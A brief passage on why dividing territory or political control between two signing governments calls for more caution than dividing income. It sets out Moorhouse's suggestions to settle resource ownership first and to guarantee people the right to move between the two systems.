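Dividing territory or political control needs more caution than dividing income, because it could lock billions of people into the rule of whichever two governments signed. A larger share for their government might do those people little good. Moorhouse suggests that early deals could settle who owns resources and leave plans for using them until later. Governments could also guarantee people the right to move between the two systems, which would give citizens who never signed some protection against both governments.
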